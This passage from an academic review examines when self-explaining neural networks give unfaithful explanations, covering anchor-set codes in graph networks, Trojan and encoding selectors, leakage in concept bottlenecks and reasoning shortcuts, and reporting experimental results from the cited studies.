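In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for self-explainable graph networks, whose two parts they call the extractor and the classifier.

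They illustrate it with graphs made of red and blue nodes connected at random. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which have no connections. The extractor could work as follows:

- If there are at least as many red nodes as blue, return the green node.
- If there are more blue nodes than red, return the violet node.

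The classifier outputs 0 for green and 1 for violet, and is always right. But every graph contains both green and violet nodes, so their presence is no evidence about the label. The extractor has to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes to choose correctly between green and violet, and the explanation includes no red or blue nodes.

Azzolin and colleagues call a set of nodes like this an anchor set. It contains one node for each class, and every node in it appears in every graph. Their Theorem 1 also assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that the extractor gives each node either the maximum score or a fixed baseline score, and that the explanation is never empty. Under these conditions, the expected loss is as low as possible when the extractor returns the anchor node for the correct class and the classifier maps each anchor node back to its class. The theorem covers five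 published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN).

The proof for SMGNN is short. The model's loss is the prediction loss plus a penalty of λ₁ times the average node score and a term that is zero when every score is 0 or 1. With the anchor code, the prediction loss is zero, one node has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, so the total loss in a graph with |V| nodes is λ₁/|V|. Only an empty explanation would have a lower loss, and the theorem doesn't allow one. An explanation that showed 20 red nodes and 25 blue ones would have a penalty 45 times as large.

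The task doesn't determine which colour stands for which class. If the extractor and the classifier both swapped green and violet, accuracy would stay the same. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore give the same explanation for opposite answers.

Many real datasets have no node that appears in every graph, so Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to small groups of connected nodes. Several groups can stand for the same class, provided every graph contains at least one group for its class and no group stands for two classes. Using these groups as a code gives a loss no higher than showing the true explanation, as long as the groups are no larger than the true explanation.

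Degenerate explanations can also be stable. In the example, the green node remains the explanation after small changes to the graph unless blue nodes come to outnumber red ones, in which case the correct label changes too. A user who tested whether the explanation stayed the same as long as the answer did would find nothing wrong.

### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe two ways a selector for text can mislead its users. One is the Trojan explanation, in which the highlighted text carries the answer in a way the user would not expect. The pattern of highlighting alone may reveal the class, as with the first and last words. The selector may instead encode the class in arbitrary features of the text, such as commas for one class and full stops for another, or the number of capital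 letters. One class can also serve as a default, which the predictor outputs whenever it receives no evidence for the others. Whether an explanation is a Trojan depends on what the user expects, and Jacovi and Goldberg see no limit to the possible codes, so developers could not list and forbid them all.

A dominant selector can determine the answer without using a secret code. The predictor may use a highlighted word in its ordinary sense, but the selector has already determined the answer from something else. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting, and whose writer is disappointed only that it was short. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative and highlights "disappointed".

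In this example, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" is, partly because people also write "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But developers trained the selector to imitate the reasons people give, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector therefore bases its choice on "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. To the user, this looks like an innocent mistake about one word.

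Some invented numbers show why the predictor learns to rely on this. Suppose 70% of reviews that contain "disappointed" are negative, but 95% of those that also contain "Iran" are negative. If the selector highlights "disappointed" only when "Iran" is present, 95% of the reviews in which the predictor receives "disappointed" are negative. The predictor can then make a confident prediction from a word that is fairly weak evidence by itself. This is encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition because the selector's choice of the word adds information about the label. They give a similar example in which a reviewer had a "terrible" day and saw a film that was "not great". The selector highlights "terrible", the stronger sign of a bad review, although it does not describe the film.

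Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these models, which developers present as selecting words and then predicting, may actually predict, select, and predict again. The selector would first make a hidden prediction, then choose words that lead the predictor to the same result. In another of their examples, a model reads a long, mixed review of a book holder, highlights only the word "nice", and predicts that the review is positive. A user who wants to dispute that decision cannot tell whether the remarks about sturdiness affected it, because they may have influenced the choice of "nice". A model that highlighted a fuller summary would look safer, but ordinary joint training would not stop it from making a hidden prediction too.

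Jacovi and Goldberg describe Trojan explanations as faithful but useless, while Azzolin and colleagues call their green and violet nodes "unambiguously unfaithful". They are using different standards. In research on text, a highlight counts as faithful if the predictor provably received nothing else, and a Trojan explanation passes that test. Azzolin and colleagues compare the explanation with the whole network, including the extractor, which used inputs it did not show. The whole-network standard is the right one for a user who asks why the model called the film review negative, because "Iran" changed the outcome even though the predictor never received the word.

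### Whether training finds these solutions

These results establish premise 2 for the models they cover, but they do not show that training must produce unfaithful explanations. They concern the lowest possible loss, while real training adjusts the weights in small steps and may stop well short of it.

Jethani and colleagues tested jointly trained selectors on data with a known control-flow feature. The selectors sometimes kept that feature, although the optimum in Lemma 2 leaves it out. The researchers attribute this to incomplete optimisation in one method. In another method, developers fix the number of features in advance, and if that number is large enough, the selector can include the control-flow feature without extra penalty.

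Yu and colleagues think codes are less likely to develop when the model predicts a number, such as a rating, than when it predicts a class, because numerical targets give the selector more detailed feedback during training.

Azzolin and colleagues stress that Theorem 1 shows only that some of the best solutions are degenerate. Some networks they trained in the ordinary way produced explanations that contained the relevant part of the input, such as the digit in an image. But they add that developers can't control which kind of solution training reaches.

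Better training would not necessarily help. If the best solution to the training problem is an encoding one, a more powerful selector or a longer training run could lower the loss and make the explanations worse. Jethani and colleagues point out that, in that case, training several selectors and using a test for encoding to pick the best can work only if training has optimised the objective poorly.

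## How often trained explainers do this

Some explainers develop an unintended code with their predictor during ordinary training. How often this happens depends on the architecture, the data and how strongly developers favour short explanations. On one test for graph networks, the share of explanations that fail ranges from zero to 99.5%.

### A digit from a single pixel

Jethani and colleagues tested two published selector methods, L2X and INVASE, on the MNIST digits. L2X sets a maximum number of pixels in advance, while INVASE adds a penalty for each pixel kept. Both train the selector and predictor together. The researchers also built their own joint selector, BASE-X, to control for differences in optimisation. For each method, they tried several settings and chose the one that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the 97.8% accuracy of a network given the whole image.

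L2X's predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time from only one pixel per image. The researchers then gave the same pixels to an independent evaluator, a network that had trained on randomly masked images and so could not have learned L2X's code. The evaluator scored 11.4%, no better than answering "1" every time, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones.

| Data | Selector | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the independent evaluator |
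|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| MNIST digits | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| MNIST digits | BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-rays | BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% |

The evaluator had trained on images with about half their pixels visible, so a low score on a single pixel could partly reflect how different that input was from its training data. This hardly matters for L2X, because its predictor could reach 96.0% from one pixel only by using the pixel's position. BASE-X also used a code for some digits. It kept few or no pixels for ones and sevens, so an almost blank explanation could indicate the digit.

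The INVASE result is harder to interpret because INVASE kept much the same pixels whatever the digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. Some of its 43-point gap may come from the evaluator having had little training on such masks. A selector that the researchers trained with a separate predictor lost only 7 points on the same evaluator. But that predictor, like the evaluator, was trained on random masks, so the comparison probably makes the joint methods look somewhat worse than they are.

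The chest X-ray experiment is closer to medical practice. The task was to detect an enlarged heart, which doctors diagnose by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest. About half of the 5,600 images showed the condition, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With L2X's selections, the evaluator scored 54.0%. This is indistinguishable from guessing, because the test set had only 300 images and the margin of error is about 6 points. L2X's own predictor scored 21 points higher, a gap too large to be sampling error.

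Two radiologists also ranked four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected regions contained enough information for a diagnosis. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57. The radiologists' rankings measure how useful the regions are to a doctor, not how the network used them.

### Missing the feature that decides

Jethani and colleagues also measured how often selectors leave out a control-flow feature, like the troponin result in the chest-pain example. They generated three datasets whose examples each consist of eleven random numbers. The sign of the eleventh number determines which of two formulas sets the probability of the label, and each formula uses a different set of two or four of the other numbers. A complete explanation must therefore always include the eleventh number.

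| Selector | Missed in dataset 1 | Missed in dataset 2 | Missed in dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 75.7% | 68.8% | 38.5% |
| INVASE | 58.9% | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| BASE-X | 65.0% | 75.5% | 72.8% |

The theoretical optimum would miss this feature every time, and all three selectors missed it less often. L2X did best on the third dataset, where it could select up to five features, one more than either formula uses. On the other two datasets it could select only four, and one of the formulas used all four places.

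Most of the features the selectors did show were relevant. On the first dataset, only 1.3% of INVASE's selections were irrelevant, so a user who checked each one would find almost nothing wrong.

The independent evaluator was also much worse at revealing this failure than at revealing the one-pixel code. On the first dataset, L2X missed the deciding feature in about three-quarters of cases, yet the evaluator scored 68.4% on L2X's selections, slightly above the 67.1% of L2X's own predictor. An auditor who compared only these two accuracies would conclude the explanations were fine. The researchers could detect the omission because they had written the formulas.

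### Predicting the answer from the mask alone

For text, Jacovi and Goldberg tested trained selectors by training a new classifier to predict the model's decision from the mask of highlighted positions alone, without the words. If the highlighted words were all that mattered and their positions were unrelated to the decision, this classifier should do no better than chance.

The tests covered two jointly trained designs, one from 2016 and one from 2019, and FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor one after the other. A dash means no result was reported because training did not converge.

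| Dataset | Chance | Joint, 2016 | Joint, 2019 | Separate (FRESH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |
| AG News topics | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups topics | 5.0% | – | 9.5% | 11.1% |

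The masks from the joint designs predict the decision clearly better than chance, except for the 2016 design's masks on Evidence Inference, which were almost useless.

A second experiment tested whether punctuation in the highlighted text encoded the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg counted the commas, full stops, brackets, capital letters and similar features in the highlighted text, measured its length, and predicted the decision from those numbers. On IMDB, the predictions were correct 57.8% of the time for the 2016 design, against 51.2% when the same features came from the full review. On AG News, the two joint designs reached 46.8% and 47.7%, against 41.4% for the full text. These superficial features were therefore more informative in the selected text than in the original.

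Neither experiment shows that the predictor used the signal, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. A mask can also be informative without co-adaptation. If unhappy reviewers tend to give their verdict in the first sentence and happy ones in the last, a selector that always highlights the verdict will produce masks that reveal the class. The results for FRESH suggest that something like this does happen, because its masks also beat chance even though its selector and predictor could not adapt to each other. On IMDB, the joint design's masks were 15 points more predictive than FRESH's, which is some evidence of co-adaptation. The difference was only about 2 points on electronics reviews, and FRESH's masks were more predictive on the last two datasets in the table.

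The amount of information in the selection also matters. L2X's choice of pixel was enough to identify nearly every digit. By contrast, 69.1% accuracy on an evenly split two-way decision shows only that the mask carries at least 0.11 of the one bit needed to settle it. A better classifier might extract more, but this result is compatible with a predictor that relies mainly on the words.

### How a selector creates a false correlation

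Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a code can arise by chance from sampling, even if the selector has not already worked out the answer and the dataset itself contains no misleading correlations.

Suppose we have 100 positive and 100 negative beer reviews, and every one contains a full stop. The full stop is then no evidence about the class. Early in training, the selector happens to pick it in 30 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones:

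P(positive | review contains a full stop) = 0.5

P(positive | selector picked the full stop) = 30/50 = 0.6

The predictor receives only what the selector picks, so it learns to treat a full stop as a weak sign of a positive review. Picking the full stop then lowers the loss on positive reviews and raises it on negative ones, so the selector learns to pick it more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones. The correlation between picking the full stop and the review being positive grows with each round, although the reviews stay the same.

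To test how easily a predictor learns such patterns, Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding the selector for accuracy, so it picked about 10% of each review more or less at random. They then trained a predictor on these fragments. On reviews of beer aroma, this predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real information about the beer.

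That 95% accuracy did not carry over to the validation reviews, so much of it was memorisation. The experiment shows that a predictor can fit meaningless fragments, which would have to be the first step in the feedback loop, but not that the loop ends in a code that works on new reviews.

Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence from ordinary joint training. They trained an attacker, a second selector that picks words from a review to make the existing predictor give the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The attacker succeeded at a high rate against the standard joint model. When the researchers also trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, the success rate fell to around 50%, close to guessing. However, some successful attacks may have relied on real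 positive words rather than a meaningless pattern. For example, a reviewer who disliked a beer's aroma may have praised its taste, and the attacker could have picked out that praise.

The study also compares the selected words with those that human annotators marked as the reason for each label. On hotel service, a standard joint model classified 97.5% of reviews correctly, but people had marked only 34% of the words it selected. On beer aroma, with about 10% of each text selected, people had marked 81% of the selected words. This overlap measures plausibility, or whether the selected words look like reasons to people, so a low figure doesn't prove that the model used a code. It does show that a model can classify accurately while mostly selecting words that people didn't mark.

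### Graph networks under ordinary training

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested three kinds of self-explainable graph network on four small datasets, two of molecules and two of artificial graphs. They compared each explanation with a random piece of the same size from the same graph.

The explanations were often no better than the random pieces. One network, a version of PIGNN, classified every graph correctly in an artificial dataset where the label depends on whether the graph contains a house shape or a five-node ring. When Christiansen and colleagues gave it only its own explanations, it got 59% of the graphs wrong, compared with 50% when they gave it random pieces. The same network did much better on molecules labelled for whether they can enter the brain. Its answer changed in 7% of cases with only its explanation and in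 20% with a random piece.

Christiansen and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and something other than a code may have caused them. PIGNN compares parts of the graph with prototypes, which are typical patterns it has learned, and predicts from how well they match. The researchers suggest that such explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but become inaccurate when translated back into nodes and edges.

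Azzolin and colleagues looked for degenerate explanations. They trained three designs with their normal losses and adjusted the settings to favour short explanations. They kept each explanation in place, randomly deleted other parts of the graph, and rejected the explanation as insufficient if any deletion changed the prediction.

| Dataset | GSAT: accuracy / rejected | SMGNN: accuracy / rejected | DIR: accuracy / rejected |
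|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 100.0% / 59.3% | 98.9% / 86.8% | 98.0% / 70.2% |
| MNIST digits as graphs | 94.7% / 2.4% | 86.8% / 99.5% | Failed to learn |
| Molecules that may cause mutations | 80.6% / 64.5% | 77.9% / 75.2% | Failed to learn |
| Film-review sentences | 84.0% / 0.0% | 83.0% / 4.3% | 82.5% / 49.5% |

In the digit graphs, each node is a small patch of the image. SMGNN's explanations mostly highlighted background patches, while GSAT's covered the digit and some of its surroundings. On a standard measure of how well the explanations match the patches that make up the digit, SMGNN scored 43.2% and GSAT 82.5%, where chance is 50%.

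Some of the codes look much like those the theory describes. In one training run on the red-and-blue task, SMGNN highlighted the irrelevant green and violet nodes whenever the label was 0 and gave every node a score of zero whenever the label was 1. On the film sentences, one DIR network highlighted the comma and full stop in negative sentences and often highlighted words such as "and", "of" and "it" in positive ones.

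The test rejects incomplete explanations as well as codes. In the red-and-blue task, one GSAT network explained its answers with roughly a single red or blue node, depending on which colour was more common. The colour is relevant, but one node does not show that the network had to compare all the nodes. The test rejected 58.7% of these explanations because they left out part of the reason.

A low rejection rate can be misleading too. GSAT's rate on film sentences was 0.0%, but it had given every word nearly the maximum score, so its explanation was the entire sentence and the test had nothing left to delete. SMGNN's 4.3% on the same data is more encouraging, because SMGNN picked out words such as "worst", "tragic" and "superficial".

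### Why the rates differ so much

The results depend partly on how strongly training favors short explanations. On the digit graphs, Azzolin and colleagues made SMGNN's two explanation penalties 100 times stronger than in their standard setup but left GSAT's settings alone, so the contrast between 99.5% and 2.4% is not a fair ranking of the two designs. On the film sentences, they kept SMGNN's penalties at their standard strength, and it did well. For DIR, they cut the share of each graph that an explanation could include from 50% to 1% on the red-and-blue task and from 60% to 10% on the sentences. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points in each case, even though the explanations in the first task had become far too short to contain the real reason.

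The data matter because only some predictions have short reasons. A single word such as "worst" can settle the class of a film review, so a selector can be both brief and informative. Recognising a digit or comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes takes many inputs, so under a strong enough penalty only a code can be both brief and accurate. DIR's use of commas and full stops shows that a network may learn a code even when short reasons are available.

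Differences in architecture probably also contribute. SMGNN's penalty pushes the scores of unimportant nodes towards zero, which removes them from the classifier's input. GSAT treats each score as the probability that a node gets through, and pushes the scores of unimportant nodes towards a baseline, which was 0.7 for the digit graphs. Its classifier therefore received most of the digit and had little need for a code. On the red-and-blue task the baseline was 0.3, and the test rejected many more of GSAT's explanations. But the baseline was also 0.7 for the molecules, where the rejection rate was 64.5%, so the baseline can't account for all of the difference.

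Results also depend on chance. Azzolin and colleagues trained most models five times from different random starting points. SMGNN's rejection rate on the red-and-blue task had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across those runs. A developer who gets good explanations from one training run cannot assume that retraining will produce good ones.

### Beyond small classifiers

These figures do not estimate how often explainers in commercial or hospital use behave this way, because the researchers chose tasks in which they could recognise a failure and often chose settings that favour very short explanations. The chest X-ray experiment comes closest to a realistic case. It used a standard 121-layer image network, but only one diagnosis and 300 test images.

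Most of the other models were small. The MNIST selectors had three hidden layers of 200 units each, and the graph networks had two layers in each part. In slides for a May 2026 seminar, Azzolin and colleagues write that their insights carry over to graph transformers, a newer and more flexible kind of network. The theoretical argument may well carry over, since it depends on the loss, not the model's size, but the rejection rates above come from the older kind of network.

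In theory, a more powerful selector could make the problem worse, but a model that has already learned a language may use meaningful words more easily than punctuation.

Liu and colleagues' results bear on this indirectly. They trained FR, a joint method designed to discourage codes, first with a small recurrent network and then with BERT, a much larger language model pretrained on a lot of text. They scored how well the selected words matched the words people had marked on a scale from 0 to 100, which combined the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the model had selected.

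| Beer reviews, about 10% of text selected | FR with a small recurrent network | FR with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| Aroma | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| Palate | 60.2 | 30.9 |

The larger model's selections matched human reasons only about half as well. The BERT runs also left out a training term that favours unbroken phrases, so size may not be the cause. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a still larger language model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, to classify reviews and quote its reasons. Its quotations scored 60.2, 59.8 and 50.4 for overlap with the human-marked words on the same three tasks. They measured only this overlap, so we don't know whether the model's choice of quotations also signalled the answer.

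## What a constrained architecture guarantees

Defenders of built-in explanation can answer the regress argument by pointing to the wiring. If a network computes its prediction from the explanation and from nothing else, the explanation cannot be a mere story added afterwards. In symbols,

explanation = q(input), prediction = g(explanation).

Two patients with the same explanation must then receive the same prediction. Anyone can confirm this without a learned auditor by reading the program that defines the network. The guarantee holds for every input, including X-rays unlike any in the training data, which calibration on examples cannot ensure. In Durán and Jongsma's example, the doctor had no grounds for believing that the interpreting algorithm described the classifier, but here the explanation is a step in the classifier's own computation.

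But this guarantee covers only g. It leaves open why q produced this explanation rather than another, and whether each part means what its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling a short program such as find-max-num(filter(find())). The program is easy to follow, but each of its three steps is a separate neural network, and there is little assurance that the "filter" network performs the operation it is named for.

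| Design | What the wiring guarantees | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on concepts (SENN) | The displayed scores and weights add up to the output | The networks that compute the scores and the weights |
| Hard mask | The predictor receives no hidden pixel | How the selector chose, and how the predictor uses what it receives |
| Concept bottleneck | The prediction depends only on the concept scores | The network that turns the image into scores |
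| Short rule on the raw inputs | The rule is the whole computation | Nothing |

### A sum whose weights can move

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built SENN by loosening linear regression in stages. One network computes the concept scores h and another computes the weights θ, afresh for each input x:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Their general definition replaces the plain sum with a function g of the k products, and sets five conditions:

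- P1: g is monotone and completely additively separable, so each product makes its own contribution.
- P2: The output never falls when one of the products rises.
- P3: The weights change only as fast as the concepts do. Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood, and a number L, for which ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.
- P4: Each concept score is an interpretable representation of the input.
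- P5: The number of concepts, k, is small.

A plain sum meets P1 and P2 automatically, while P4 and P5 depend on the application. P3 is hard to meet because θ is a deep network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remark that without further constraints the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network. For example, if there is a single concept whose score is always 1, the formula becomes f(x) = θ(x), and θ can be any function the network can represent. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also put most of the model's capacity in θ. In their network for small colour photographs, two convolutional layers compute the concepts and five compute the weights.

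To encourage P3, they add a penalty to the loss:

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf describes how the output changes as each pixel changes, and Jₕ describes how the concept scores change. With constant weights the two terms would be equal. Applying the product rule to f shows what remains when the weights are not constant:

penalty = ‖h₁(x)∇ₓθ₁(x) + … + hₖ(x)∇ₓθₖ(x)‖

The penalty measures how quickly the weights change near a given image, with each weight's change scaled by its concept's score. On handwritten digits, it reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one tried.

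### The scanner mark

An invented example shows what the penalty allows. Suppose a SENN grades knee images using two concepts, joint space narrowing and bone spurs, and a positive output means severe arthritis. Both concepts are fully present in the images we consider, so h = (1, 1). Some images come from a scanner that prints a small mark in one corner, and the weight network has learned to respond to that mark.

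| Image | Weights θ | Output | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0.8 | Severe |
| Mark | (−0.8, 0) | −0.8 × 1 + 0 × 1 = −0.8 | Mild |

The sum is exact in both rows. The weights are constant on either side of the switch, so the penalty is zero for any image that clearly has or clearly lacks the mark. It would rise only for a half-printed mark, and the training data contain none. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test faithfulness by setting a concept's weight to zero and measuring how much the prediction changes. The example also passes that test, since removing the narrowing term lowers the output from 0.8 to 0. Yet the mark, which appears in neither explanation, accounts for the whole difference between the two grades.

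A careful radiologist might find it odd that narrowing counts against severe arthritis in the second image, but I could have chosen weights that hide this. With a cut-off of 0.5, switching the weights between (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0) would also change the grade, and each explanation would look sensible by itself. The mark is a control-flow feature, like the troponin result in the chest-pain example.

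P3 does not exclude this model, because P3 is local and the weights are constant in a small neighbourhood of every real image. A global version would exclude it, because if one number L had to work for every pair of images, two images with the same concept scores would need the same weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider such a bound but set it aside as possibly too restrictive for real data. The bound would also turn the SENN into a concept bottleneck, since the weights, and therefore the whole prediction, would depend only on the concepts.

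### Attacking the concepts

Stable weights are little help if the concepts are unstable. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, trained a SENN with twelve concepts on handwritten digits. They searched for small changes to an image that would change the concept scores but not the predicted digit. In one case they altered a 9 until its concept scores were close to those of a 2. The network still classified it as a 9, and the weights hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered image's concept scores were typically closer to those of some image of a different digit than an ordinary image's scores are to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

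Neither P3 nor the penalty limits how fast h can change. The stability score that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, so a large change in the concepts makes the explanation look more stable.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network that compares an image with learned prototype digits and combines the distances using fixed weights, which give it a perfect stability score. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was 0.23 from the nearest prototype of a 2. Afterward, that distance was 1.12 and the closest prototype overall was a 0, at 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a 2.

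These failures came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often ordinary images have misleading concepts. Both networks still computed their answers from the displayed concepts, so the wiring guarantee held. But in these cases the concepts didn't have the meaning a person would give them. Someone told that the image most resembled a 0, and that the network therefore answered "2", would reasonably conclude that the distances don't measure resemblance as people understand it.

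### What a hard mask leaves out

A hard mask prevents the predictor from using the values of masked pixels. But the selector receives the whole image, so its choice of pixels can encode the answer. Even without such encoding, a model that picks words and passes them to a complex network reveals which words it uses but not how it uses them, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out.

This second gap can be large. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) study an idealised graph network whose extractor either keeps or drops each edge entirely and whose classifier gives the true label for any graph or fragment. The assumption about the classifier rules out the earlier example of the green and violet nodes, since a classifier that is right about every fragment cannot treat an irrelevant node as a code for a label. They prove that, under these assumptions,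 the usual losses are lowest exactly when each explanation is a smallest subgraph that receives the same label as the whole graph.

A single edge with its two endpoints satisfies both the rule "the graph has at least one edge" and the rule "every node has at least one edge". For any graph that satisfies both rules, a network following either one would give this same explanation, and the user couldn't tell which rule it used. The explanation for a negative answer may be even stranger. If a graph has three nodes and only two of them share an edge, it fails the second rule because the third node is isolated. But any of the three nodes, shown alone, also fails that rule, so the network may display one of the two connected nodes as its explanation.

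A single edge is sufficient here but may not be necessary. If the network follows the first rule and the graph has ten edges, deleting the displayed edge leaves nine, and the prediction stays the same. An explanation that was both sufficient and necessary would have to include all ten.

The guarantee is stronger when the task is to detect whether a graph contains a certain pattern, such as a ring of atoms in a molecule. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if the pattern is present, a smallest explanation fixes the label no matter which other parts of the graph are added back. Comparing the number of red nodes with the number of blue ones is not a task of this kind.

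### Concepts that carry too much

In a concept bottleneck, only the concept scores affect the grade, so no separate weight network can respond to a scanner mark. But a score is a number with many decimals, and the user may read it only as "present" or "absent". Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "leakage" to mean information that the scores carry beyond the true concepts. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts records. A jointly trained model may encode this in the tumour-grade score, and a doctor who corrected that score could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to tumour grade.

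In one of their simplest experiments, the label is 1 if either of two concepts is present. The scores below illustrate how leakage could arise in that task.

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | 1 | 0.4 |
| Present | Either | 1 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score is right about concept 1 every time, and it also settles the label without any help from concept 2. Parisini and colleagues measure the surplus as

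leakage = max(0, [I(score; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label)),

averaged over the concepts. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and H is entropy. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the label's entropy is 0.81 bits. The true concept reveals 0.31 of them and the score reveals all 0.81, so the leakage for concept 1 is 0.50/0.81, or about 0.62.

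This may not show up in accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, and both were 100% accurate on the concepts and on the labels. When the predictors were given the true concepts instead of the predicted scores, one did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, and the other did 67 percentage points worse.

A hard bottleneck cannot leak, because developers train the concept network and the predictor independently and round every score to 0 or 1. Auditors can therefore use it to check a leakage measure, as they would use melting ice to check a thermometer. An older measure, which trains extra networks to predict one concept from another's score, failed this check. It gave hard bottlenecks values about as high as those of models that leak substantially, while the mutual-information measure stayed close to zero. *Measuring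 Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the stability of its own measure depended on the learned classifier used to estimate it. A learned auditor can mislead, as the regress argument warns, but here auditors can detect the error by testing it on a model they know does not leak.

Recent tests suggest that leakage remains common in bottlenecks with continuous scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.05 for a standard bottleneck and 0.10 and 0.11 for two designs with richer concept representations, each from one training run. A fourth design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the prediction passes through the bottleneck.

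*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test for leakage, in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images before training. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage. A label-free bottleneck, which needs no human concept labels, leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

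### Why blocking leakage costs accuracy

Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to several causes, including weak concept training and missing concepts. Strengthening concept training never eliminated leakage in their jointly trained models. When the researchers removed a good share of the concepts from a dataset, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A simple predictor can also increase leakage. Developers often use a linear final layer because people can read its weights. But if the true relation between concepts and label isn't linear, joint training can distort the concept scores to compensate. The final layer's weights are still readable, but the network before it takes over part of the prediction. Leakage rose in seven of nine such comparisons.

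*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. With 22 named attributes of birds, a bottleneck with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the species correctly. A model that added 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 scores reached 73.3%.

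Espinosa Zarlenga added a training term that rewarded the larger model for predicting well when given the true attributes, so that its predictions would depend on them. The larger model then used the attributes much as the smaller one did. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species belonged to the same attributes in both models, compared with 4.5 for two low-leakage models trained from different starting points. Without the added term, the overlap was only 2.0.

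This is good evidence that a leaky model can make sensible use of its named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga further argues that, when concepts are missing, a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions either. I would apply the distinction between correctness and faithfulness here. A non-leaky model lacks some of the attributes that determine the species, so it cannot explain why the bird is a tern, but it can still explain why it predicted "tern", because that prediction depends only on the 22 displayed scores. The named attributes probably don't fully explain the larger model's additional correct answers.

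### Concepts that mean something else

Leakage adds information to a concept that is otherwise right. If nobody supplies concept labels, the network may learn different concepts altogether. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study a task in which the model receives images of two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits. But a network could learn one concept for all even digits and another for all odd ones, and predict "odd" whenever it assigns the two images different concepts. It would be right every time, although it could not distinguish a 3 from a 7.

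Bortolotti and colleagues call such a solution a joint reasoning shortcut, because the concepts, the rule that combines them, or both can differ from what people intended. For the digits 0 to 4, they counted 64 shortcuts when the correct rule is built in and about 100,000 when the network also learns the rule, as most concept models do.

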